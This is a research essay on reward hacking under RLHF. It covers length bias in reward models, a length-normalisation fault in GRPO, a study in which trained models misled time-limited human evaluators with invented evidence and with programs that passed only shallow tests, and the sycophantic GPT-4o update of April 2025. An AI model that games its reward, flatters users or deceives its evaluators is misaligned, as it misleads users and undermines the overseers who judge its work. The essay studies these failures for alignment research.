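Longer answers after RLHF support the multitask model only if the reward for length and the ease of writing more explain them better than other causes do. People often cite longer answers as proof that RLHF directs effort toward whatever is easy to measure. A reward model can probably measure length almost exactly, and a policy can always write more.

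### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each conversation, and a hidden instruction made one worse, so nobody had to compare them. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

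To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the rewards before and after training within each bucket. If training had only made answers longer, an answer of a given length would have earned the same reward as before.

The KL version of the multitask model predicts how much of the gain should appear within the buckets. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between reward and length among the reference policy's answers to one prompt, and suppose that the two are jointly normal. Average reward then rises by $\sigma_r^2/\beta$ and average length by $\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_\ell/\beta$. In the reference policy's answers, each extra unit of length comes with $\rho\,\sigma_r/\sigma_\ell$ more reward, so the added length accounts for

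$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r}{\sigma_\ell}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_\ell}{\beta} = \rho^2\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\beta},$$

which is a share $\rho^2$ of the whole gain. The remaining $1-\rho^2$ should appear within the buckets. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation in sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so we can compare this prediction with their results.

| Data | Correlation of reward with length | Predicted gain within buckets | Observed | Observed with a KL penalty three times as strong |
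|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 48% | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 55% | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 70% | 53% | 57% |

The prediction ranks the three datasets correctly but underestimates the role of length in all of them. Regressional Goodhart makes the same numerical predictions, so the error counts equally against it. Part of the error may come from the buckets, which pool different prompts. On WebGPT, few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so the 2% figure depends on a small overlap. But the error remains under the stronger KL penalty, which suggests that length was easier to change during training than the KL penalty implies.

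### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length and gives the highest reward at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the model before RL and kept the longest. Simulated judges built on OpenAI's models compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the model before RL. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

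| Data | Reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the learned reward models were hardly better than counting tokens. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the models trained with a length reward did better than picking the longest of eight sampled answers, even though their answers were shorter.

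This is hard to explain with the KL version of the multitask model. The KL-optimal policy and best-of-n both treat equally rewarded answers alike, so under this reward neither should improve answers of a given length. The extra gain suggests that training did improve them, although nothing rewarded that. (Or quality may peak at a moderate length that happened to match the formula's target.) Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learnt to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens, and win rates fell to 53% and 51% respectively.

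### Four possible causes

Reward models may favour longer answers because raters do, or because length helps predict a quality that the models measure poorly. Answers may also get longer because length is easy to vary, or because of the training algorithm itself. These causes can act together, but each has distinct implications.

| Cause | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer longer answers | People choose padded answers over concise ones with the same content |
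| Length stands in for a poorly read quality | A reward model that reads content better gives length less weight, although the raters' choices are the same |
| Length is easy to vary | Under one reward model, policies whose answers varied more in length before training lengthen more |
| The algorithm favours length | Answers lengthen under a reward that ignores length, and stop when the algorithm changes |

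Raters' preferences explain little of the pattern. The reward model's scores followed length most closely on WebGPT, where the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, compared with 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. RLCD's labels also don't come from raters. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models gave the longer version the higher score much more often than people chose it.

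There is better evidence that length stands in for something else, as in the worked regression, where a reward model gives weight to length even though no rater values it. WebGPT was the hardest dataset to learn, with an accuracy of 61.5% against 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD, and it had the highest correlation between reward and length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through training and found that the reward models gave close to even odds on most of them. When a reward model made a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong.

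The researchers also added training pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one, which trains a reward model to favor relevant answers. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.6 percentage points, and the correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD. This would be expected if length becomes a less useful clue as a reward model gets better at judging content. It isn't a clean test, because the new pairs also weakened the association between length and preference in the data. A lower correlation also didn't always shorten answers. On RLCD, the policy trained with the new reward model wrote 112 tokens on average, compared with 94 before.

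The evidence on ease of supply is thinner. In the experiment with fictional laws, Qwen language models lengthened their answers more than Llama ones did under the same reward model, but a test would also require knowing how much length varied before training. Answers on Stack were already near the 256-token limit, which Singhal and colleagues suggest is one reason more of the gain there came from features other than length. The multitask model predicts such a shift when one rewarded quality becomes hard to supply, but technical questions may also leave more room for other improvements, and the researchers did not vary the limit.

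### How an algorithm can lengthen wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO to solve problems with checkable answers, gave steadily longer responses as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the growth came from a fault in GRPO's formula.

GRPO draws several answers to a question and computes an advantage for each by subtracting the average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is positive for answers with above-average reward and negative for those below average. The algorithm then divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it. Suppose a model writes two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, each with a reward of 0.

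| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, it favours the short one. The reward does not depend on length in either case.

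In this example, the pushes on the two short answers cancel out, and so do the pushes on the two long ones, so the fault may not raise average length. But correct answers can shrink only so far, while wrong ones can grow up to the token limit. A widening gap in length between wrong and correct answers is therefore a clearer sign of the fault. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO. Hard questions could produce the same gap, since they tend to lead to both long answers and mistakes.

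Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their explanation on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a reward for correct mathematics answers. Under GRPO, answers kept lengthening even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. They then removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Length still rose along with reward at first but did not keep growing as it had under GRPO, and wrong answers on test questions became much shorter. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes the lengthening to GRPO's averaging rules rather than to rewards for correct answers, and notes that the correction makes updates noisier.

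The same fault may affect RLHF. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used.

Still, the fault is unlikely to explain most of the growth in Singhal and colleagues' runs, because the growth stopped when they changed the reward but continued when they changed the algorithm. They trained a policy with PPO on a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and answers did not get longer. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model, answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

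### Correcting reward models for length

Developers have tried several ways to remove the reward for length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a large reward model together with a small one that received blurred input, so that the small one would pick up crude clues such as length, and used only the large one in RL. On HH-RLHF, this method lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for three standard reward models to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. For the policy whose answers had lengthened most, average length after RL fell from 689 to 586, compared with 513 before RL, and human judges gave its answers a win rate of 57% against standard PPO.

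These correlations did not predict how much answers would lengthen. The model with the lowest correlation lengthened its answers by 34%, and the one with the highest by 2%. One likely reason is that the correlations pool answers to different prompts.

The same problem affects a more thorough correction. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores whose sum predicts preferences. They trained one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then used only the second in RL. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

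But the corrected reward model was 82.4% accurate when people had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% accurate when they had chosen the shorter one. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, the reward model must still have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, compared with 78% before the correction. The correlation was close to zero because it was measured during training over batches that mixed prompts, but the reward model still usually scored the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

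Even if a reward had zero correlation with length within each prompt, it could still put weight on length. Suppose that true quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the original reward equals true quality, so it puts no weight on length. To make the reward uncorrelated with length, a developer has to subtract 0.5 for each unit of length, which penalizes long answers. At $\beta = 1$, quality then rises by 0.75 instead of 1. The negative weight on length that Fein and colleagues found in several newer reward models could have arisen this way.

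Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise any difference between the distributions of rewards for short and long answers. They point out that a reward can still depend on length when these distributions match. In their causal model, every reward that ignores length produces matching distributions, but only if the qualities people value are not themselves correlated with length.

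Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to the relation between reward and length before removing it. The reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. From the published accuracies, a standard reward model favoured it in about 65% of pairs when built on Qwen2.5 and 69% when built on Gemma 2, and the correction reduced these figures to 57% and 54%. (A reward model can exceed the human share without overrating length, because its verdicts contain none of the randomness in people's choices.)

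The effect seems weaker in recent open reward models. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 on everyday prompts, which implies that length explains about 1% of a reward gain there, compared with 30% to 52% in Singhal and colleagues' reward models. But answers still get longer, by about 170 words in Bhaskar and colleagues' 2025 runs. Both recent results come from open models, so they do not measure the effect in commercial chatbots.

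### What happens when length earns less

Several of these studies lowered the reward for length and measured something other than length, so they are relevant to the muting prediction. Their results are mixed. In the next table, the Stack and RLCD rows come from Singhal and colleagues, who report win rates against standard PPO. The Qwen and Gemma rows come from Zhao and colleagues, who used each reward model to select the preferred answers for DPO and then evaluated the trained models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10.

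| Data or model | How the reward for length changed | Tokens | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Training pairs balanced by length | 257 to 148 | 57% wins |
| RLCD | Training pairs balanced by length | 94 to 82 | 44% wins |
| RLCD | Length penalty | 94 to 72 | 44% wins |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 254 to 227 | 4.44 to 4.23 |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 267 to 250 | 3.53 to 3.84 |
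| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted length curve removed | 254 to 174 | 4.44 to 4.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | Fitted length curve removed | 267 to 189 | 3.53 to 3.99 |

Quality improved in four rows and fell in three. The multitask model allows both results, but it predicts one only if we know beforehand whether length and quality are substitutes or complements. Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-eight comparison roughly measures this. On Stack, the longest of eight answers beat an ordinary answer 57% of the time, so length and quality were complements, and rewarding length less should have lowered quality, but quality rose. On RLCD, the longest answer won only 52% of the time, which suggests little effect in either direction, yet quality fell.

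This doesn't refute the muting prediction. Balancing the training pairs produced a new reward model, which may have rewarded other qualities differently too, and accuracy on Stack fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained with the original Stack reward model also wrote up to the token limit, so many of its answers may have been cut off. Length and quality could therefore have changed from complements before training to substitutes by the end. A win rate also measures overall quality, which reward models do reward.

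Another difficulty is that, in the Qwen rows, both corrections shortened the answers, but the MT-Bench score fell under one and rose under the other. If only the reward for length had changed, the score should normally have moved in the same direction both times, unless quality peaks between the two lengths. The corrections may also have changed the rewards for other qualities, or the differences may be noise, since MT-Bench has only 80 conversations.

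*ODIN* compares policies at equal length. At 230, 245 and 260 tokens, policies trained with the corrected reward model scored 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA than policies trained with the ordinary one, and results on three other benchmarks hardly differed. The corrected reward thus seems to produce slightly more truthful answers of the same length. But this comparison does not test the muting prediction, which describes the effect of a change in length.

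When Singhal and colleagues applied a length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, training failed and the reward did not rise. By the earlier calculation, about half of the reward's variation on WebGPT and 70% on Stack was unrelated to length, so the KL-optimal policy would still have improved on something other than length. The failure again suggests that, under this training method, a model learns to write longer answers much more readily than it learns anything else.

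Growth in length is therefore weak evidence for the multitask model over its rivals. Any account that includes a known reward for length predicts longer answers, and GRPO can lengthen wrong answers without such a reward. The contrast between the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards supports the price prediction, but a Goodhart account that starts from the measured correlation explains the contrast equally well. Of these results, the shift toward other improvements on Stack, where answers had little room to grow, most resembles a reallocation of effort, but it comes from a single dataset and the muting results do not reinforce it.

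## Human raters and deployed systems

Most of the training runs described so far used a stronger model or a simulated judge to measure quality. An experimenter who uses human judges can also test whether RLHF improves answers or only people's opinion of them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks on which answers are either right or wrong but take time to check. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and to argue for its choice. They also trained a DeepSeek model of the same size to solve programming problems.

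For the first task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right. They could consult the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. For the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

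The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

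| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three cases, although the answers were hardly more correct than before. In the second case, the evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become careless. The models' errors had changed. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less, and their faulty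 programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers misled evaluators much less often than after ordinary RLHF. The programming experiment supports the prediction about relative rewards, because the two rewards differed only in whether a program had to pass all the tests or just the two easiest.

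The ordinary programming run fits the KL version of the multitask model less well. A correct program passes every test, including the two easy ones, and the KL-optimal policy raises the probability of every program that passes those two by the same factor. Suppose half of a model's programs for a problem pass the easy tests and a fifth are correct. If training continued until every program passed the easy tests, two fifths should be correct. The run did not show this kind of gain, possibly because training changed the model most on problems it could never solve. Another possible reason is causal Goodhart, in which the model learns new ways to pass easy tests without solving the problem.

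### A fault in the question-answering experiment

If correctness had merely been hard to check, the reward models should still have given it some weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more basic problem in the code. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the text that the question was about. The policy received only the opening of the text, and GPT-4o judged about 86% to 88% of these extracts too short to settle the question. Wen and colleagues mention neither fact when discussing their results, though their table of training data does not list the text among the reward models' inputs.

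In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, correctness was therefore closer to a task the employer does not measure at all than to one she measures badly. The policy could also seldom produce correct answers, so it could raise its reward only through the argument.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original set-up. When they kept Llama 3.1 but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference.

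This result fits the price prediction, but the researchers restored the text to both models at once, so the policy became able to supply correct answers at the same time as the other model became able to reward them. Restoring the text to the policy alone would separate these two changes. The multitask model predicts that correctness would then change only to the extent that correct answers happen to come with more persuasive arguments.

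The critique by Chandna and colleagues does not overturn the whole study, because they did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They found, however, that the study's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This token limit may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that Wen and colleagues attribute to RLHF.

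### Would more time for raters test the noise prediction?

Varying the time limit could test the noise prediction, but only if the limit applies to the people whose labels train the reward model. Wen and colleagues limited the time of the people who judged the finished models, and one of their reward models was trained on judgments from people with no time limit. Giving the final evaluators more time would show how many errors they can catch, but it would not change what training had rewarded.

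The regression from the section on rating datasets predicts what a suitable experiment would find. Suppose that persuasiveness and correctness correlate at 0.3 among a model's answers. Suppose also that raters value only correctness, form a noisy impression of it, and combine that impression with persuasiveness to estimate correctness as accurately as possible. The variance of the error in their impression is assumed to be inversely proportional to the time they spend, falling from 4 at three minutes to 1 at twelve.

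| Time per answer | Weight on impression of correctness | Weight on persuasiveness | Gain in correctness, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.19 | 0.24 | +0.26 |
| 12 minutes | 0.48 | 0.16 | +0.52 |
| 48 minutes | 0.78 | 0.06 | +0.80 |

Giving raters more time should thus raise the reward for correctness and lower the reward for persuasiveness. The generic form of Goodhart's law predicts a smaller gap between reward and quality but makes no prediction about persuasiveness. If hurried raters only guess more often, and don't rely on how convincing an answer sounds, they should give persuasiveness no weight under any time limit.

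An experimenter would need to measure the weight on persuasiveness by rewriting answers, because the policy's behaviour would not reveal it early in training. At a fixed $\beta$, persuasiveness initially grows by the same amount in every row. The experiment would also take a lot of rater time, since one label in the last row takes as long as sixteen in the first. Wen and colleagues list evaluators of differing ability as a question for later work.

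### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that changed what training rewarded. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and chooses how much weight to give each one. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

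A small change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal deducts 0.3 for each unit of agreement with the user, while user ratings add 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the total weight, each unit of agreement lowers the model's reward by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.06$. If they have 30%, it raises the reward by 0.06. Two changes that each shift the weights slightly can therefore look harmless when a developer tests them separately but produce a sycophantic model together. OpenAI similarly reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

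Sycophancy did not grow in the controlled runs of Wang, Du and colleagues, where neither reward model consistently favored agreement. The contrast with GPT-4o fits the prediction that sycophancy grows when the reward favors agreement, but it is weak support because several other things changed in the same GPT-4o update. OpenAI lists changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its training data, "among others", and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. According to its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also adjusted the model's default personality.

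Outsiders can't separate these causes because the reward is secret. OpenAI's account gives neither the weights nor the scores that each signal assigned to answers that agreed or disagreed with the user. The account also came after the fault appeared, and nobody had published a forecast based on the new weights. OpenAI could have made one by scoring pairs of answers to the same message, one agreeing with the user and one not, under the old and new weights.

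OpenAI's tests before release had a related weakness. The company gave the update to a small group of users and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly on such ratings should do well on them whether or not it has improved. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and based its decision on the users' response.

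Incidents like this are also a biased sample of what RLHF does. Users noticed the flattery within days. If an update had made the model a little less thorough, there might have been no complaints and no public explanation. Multitask theory predicts that training will inflate some qualities and neglect others, but neglect is much harder to notice in a single conversation. The usual complaints, that chatbots are wordy and flattering, may therefore overstate inflation relative to neglect.

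### What voters reward on comparison platforms

Developers rarely publish their reward weights, but platforms that let the public compare models do publish something close to them. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, a visitor enters a prompt and votes for one of two anonymous answers. The platform ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression in which each model has a single strength. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the style of the two answers:

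$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(S_A - S_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the models' strengths, and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$, such as the number of tokens, in model A's answer. The platform rescales the differences $z_k$ so that the coefficients $\gamma_k$ are comparable. These coefficients estimate how much voters reward each feature. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression.

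| Feature | August 2024, formatting only | August 2024, length and formatting | April 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. One standard deviation more of lists, headers or bold text adds at most about one percentage point. In July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the coefficients as fairly stable over time. It also released 140,000 votes with token and formatting counts, so anyone can re-estimate the coefficients.

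The coefficients have two advantages as estimates of how much reward each feature earns. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel. The coefficients also come from the same statistical model as a reward model, so they are in units of reward. But each depends on what else is in the regression. The coefficient for lists falls by more than two thirds once length is included, because answers with lists tend to be longer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the platform added terms for two more biases it had found in a new type of vote. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation.

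The estimated effect of length may still include the effects of qualities that nobody measured. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more correct. Rewriting experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this confounding matters a great deal. People in those experiments mostly chose the shorter version of an answer but strongly favoured lists, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in LMSYS's figures.

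A rival platform provides an even clearer example of a coefficient that may not measure what users value. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) finds that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. In its regression, voters also favour answers that take longer to load, so a developer who treated that coefficient as a measure of what users value would slow the model down. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something unmeasured could explain the link.

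Even a correct estimate would describe how much voters reward each feature, not how much a particular developer does, since the developer may train on different data. Llama 4 Maverick offers a partial way around this. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of the model in LMArena's ranking. Meta had customised it to optimise for human preference, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). This version dropped in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and tone, as expected if Meta had trained it toward what voters reward. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the version's comparisons and said it would also add the ordinary version. If the coefficients are good estimates of what voters reward, the experimental version's answers should be longer and more enthusiastic than the ordinary version's, with more emojis only to the extent that emojis accompany enthusiasm.

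## A test that existing data and open models allow

None of the training runs described so far involved measuring how a policy's qualities covary, recording a forecast and then changing one reward weight at a time. A small research group could now do this with public data and models. The checks that need no training take the least work, so they should come first.

### Models and data

The study needs a reference policy that anyone can download. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM* lists the model after training on example answers, which can serve as the reference policy, along with the DPO version, the final version and a reward model. Ai2 retrained the later stages in January 2025 because they had split text into tokens differently from the base models. It kept the old versions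 under names ending in "preview", and experimenters should not mix them with the new ones. Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM* and *Olmo-3-1025-7B* list similar stages for two other model series, on which others could repeat the study.

At least two open reward models give a separate score for each quality. In *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues present an eight-billion-parameter model with 19 scores. It combines them using weights that depend only on the prompt, so among answers to one prompt, the reward is exactly linear in the scores, as the KL version of the multitask model assumes. The names of the scores call for some caution, though, because the largest weight (0.20) for a question about synonyms for "beautiful" goes to the score named code complexity.

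NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* scores the five HelpSteer2 qualities. The recommended weights are the same for every prompt: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The model's labelling script rounds scores to whole numbers by default. An experimenter has to turn this off, because answers to one prompt may differ by less than a point. In June and July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face still hosted OLMo 2, ArmoRM and this model.

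HelpSteer2 provides human ratings under a licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA's *Announcing HelpSteer* describes the older dataset, which has about 10,000 prompts and one rating per answer. The older dataset is still better for estimating within-prompt covariances, because its four answers per prompt give three independent differences, compared with one from HelpSteer2's two answers.

### Best-of-16 without training

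The experimenter draws 512 answers to each of 300 prompts from the reference policy and scores each answer for reward and for each quality. The experimenter then uses half of the answers to estimate how each quality covaries with reward among answers to the same prompt, and the other half to simulate best-of-16. Using the same answers for both would make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

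The simulation can be exact. If $N$ answers are ranked from lowest to highest reward, Wang, Du and colleagues give the probability that answer $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ as

$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

With $N = 256$ and $n = 16$, the top answer is selected in 6.3% of draws and the next one in 5.9%. Averaging a quality over all the answers, weighted by these probabilities, gives its expected value under best-of-16. This average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 31 answers, so over 300 prompts the sampling error is about 0.01 standard deviations.

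*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the KL divergence is at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.84 nats. The square-root formula predicts that reward rises by $\sqrt{2 \times 1.84} \approx 1.92$ standard deviations at that divergence. Best-of-16 achieves slightly less, because the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A quality that correlates at 0.2 with reward should therefore rise by about 0.35 of its own standard deviation under best-of-16, slightly less than the 0.38 that the square-root formula gives.

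This check can't distinguish between the theories, because the multitask model and regressional Goodhart predict the same result. If it fails, the likely reason is that rewards are not normally distributed or that quality stops rising in proportion to reward among the best-scoring answers. That would count against using the formula in either theory. If it succeeds, the measured covariances are good enough to use in the training experiments.

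### Policies that others have already trained

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used four random seeds for each size and published the reference policies, reward models and PPO policies, including failed runs. An experimenter could use each reference policy's summaries to predict whether training would make them longer or more faithful to the post, then check the prediction against the trained policy's summaries. The experimenter could measure length by counting words, and faithfulness with an open model that detects unfaithful summaries, which *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) links to.

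If the twelve runs were independent, guessing would get at least ten directions right only 2% of the time. But the runs share their data, so the evidence would be weaker. A wrong forecast would also be hard to interpret, because the covariances may have changed during training. The experimenter can at least measure how far each policy moved by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same summaries.

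Another public pair of reward models allows a comparison like the Qwen and Llama experiment. *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2 8B RM* compares two reward models trained on UltraFeedback. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 73.6 on RewardBench and the 70-billion-parameter model scores 71.0, but the gap is much wider on ordinary chat, where they score 95.3 and 86.3. The hosting company Featherless AI offers an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on the smaller reward model and a counterpart for the larger one, *llama 3 tulu v2.5 8b uf mean 70b uf rm*. Rewriting experiments could measure how much each reward model rewards particular features of a response, and those measurements could be used to forecast how the policies differ. With only one policy for each reward model, this would be a pilot rather than a test.

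### Raising the prices of length and formatting

Length and formatting suit the symmetry test because a program can count both. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in an answer and $F$ the number of list items, each divided by its standard deviation among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The reward is

$$r = r_0 + a\,L + b\,F,$$

where $r_0$ is ArmoRM's score, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The control runs set $a = b = 0$. Other runs set $a = 0.2$ and leave $b$ at zero, and the rest do the reverse.

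Rescaling matters because reward models use very different units. *reward-lens* (2026) finds that the preferred answer typically leads by 4 to 10 points under one Skywork model but only 0.02 to 0.10 under ArmoRM. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 5 points would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$ and a lead of 0.05 by about 1.6.

Suppose length and formatting correlate at 0.4 and $\beta = 0.5$. The KL version predicts that raising the reward weight on length by 0.2 increases formatting by about $0.2 \times 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16$ standard deviations, and that raising the weight on formatting by 0.2 increases length by the same amount. The policy ends about 2 nats from the reference policy, which is close enough to compute the KL optimum by reweighting 8,192 reference answers per prompt. The experimenter can therefore check whether training reached that optimum.

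More runs could divide $\beta$ and both increases in reward weight by ten, which would move the policy much further from the starting model. If the cross effects were equal there, that would be stronger evidence for the multitask model. Unequal effects would be ambiguous, because training might not have reached the optimum, and reweighting can't check that when the policy has moved so far.

The same runs can also test the muting prediction, but someone would need to check factual accuracy and add runs with a lower price of length. For larger price changes, Wang and Huang suggest using the generalised axiom of revealed preference. This test from consumer theory shows whether an agent's choices at different budgets and prices could all come from maximising one objective.

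### Adding noise to one quality

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) obtains ArmoRM's separate scores by fitting a linear layer to saved features, using ordinary regression on a CPU. An experimenter can use the same method to make noisy versions of a reward model with little compute, by adding random errors to HelpSteer2's correctness ratings and leaving the other ratings unchanged.

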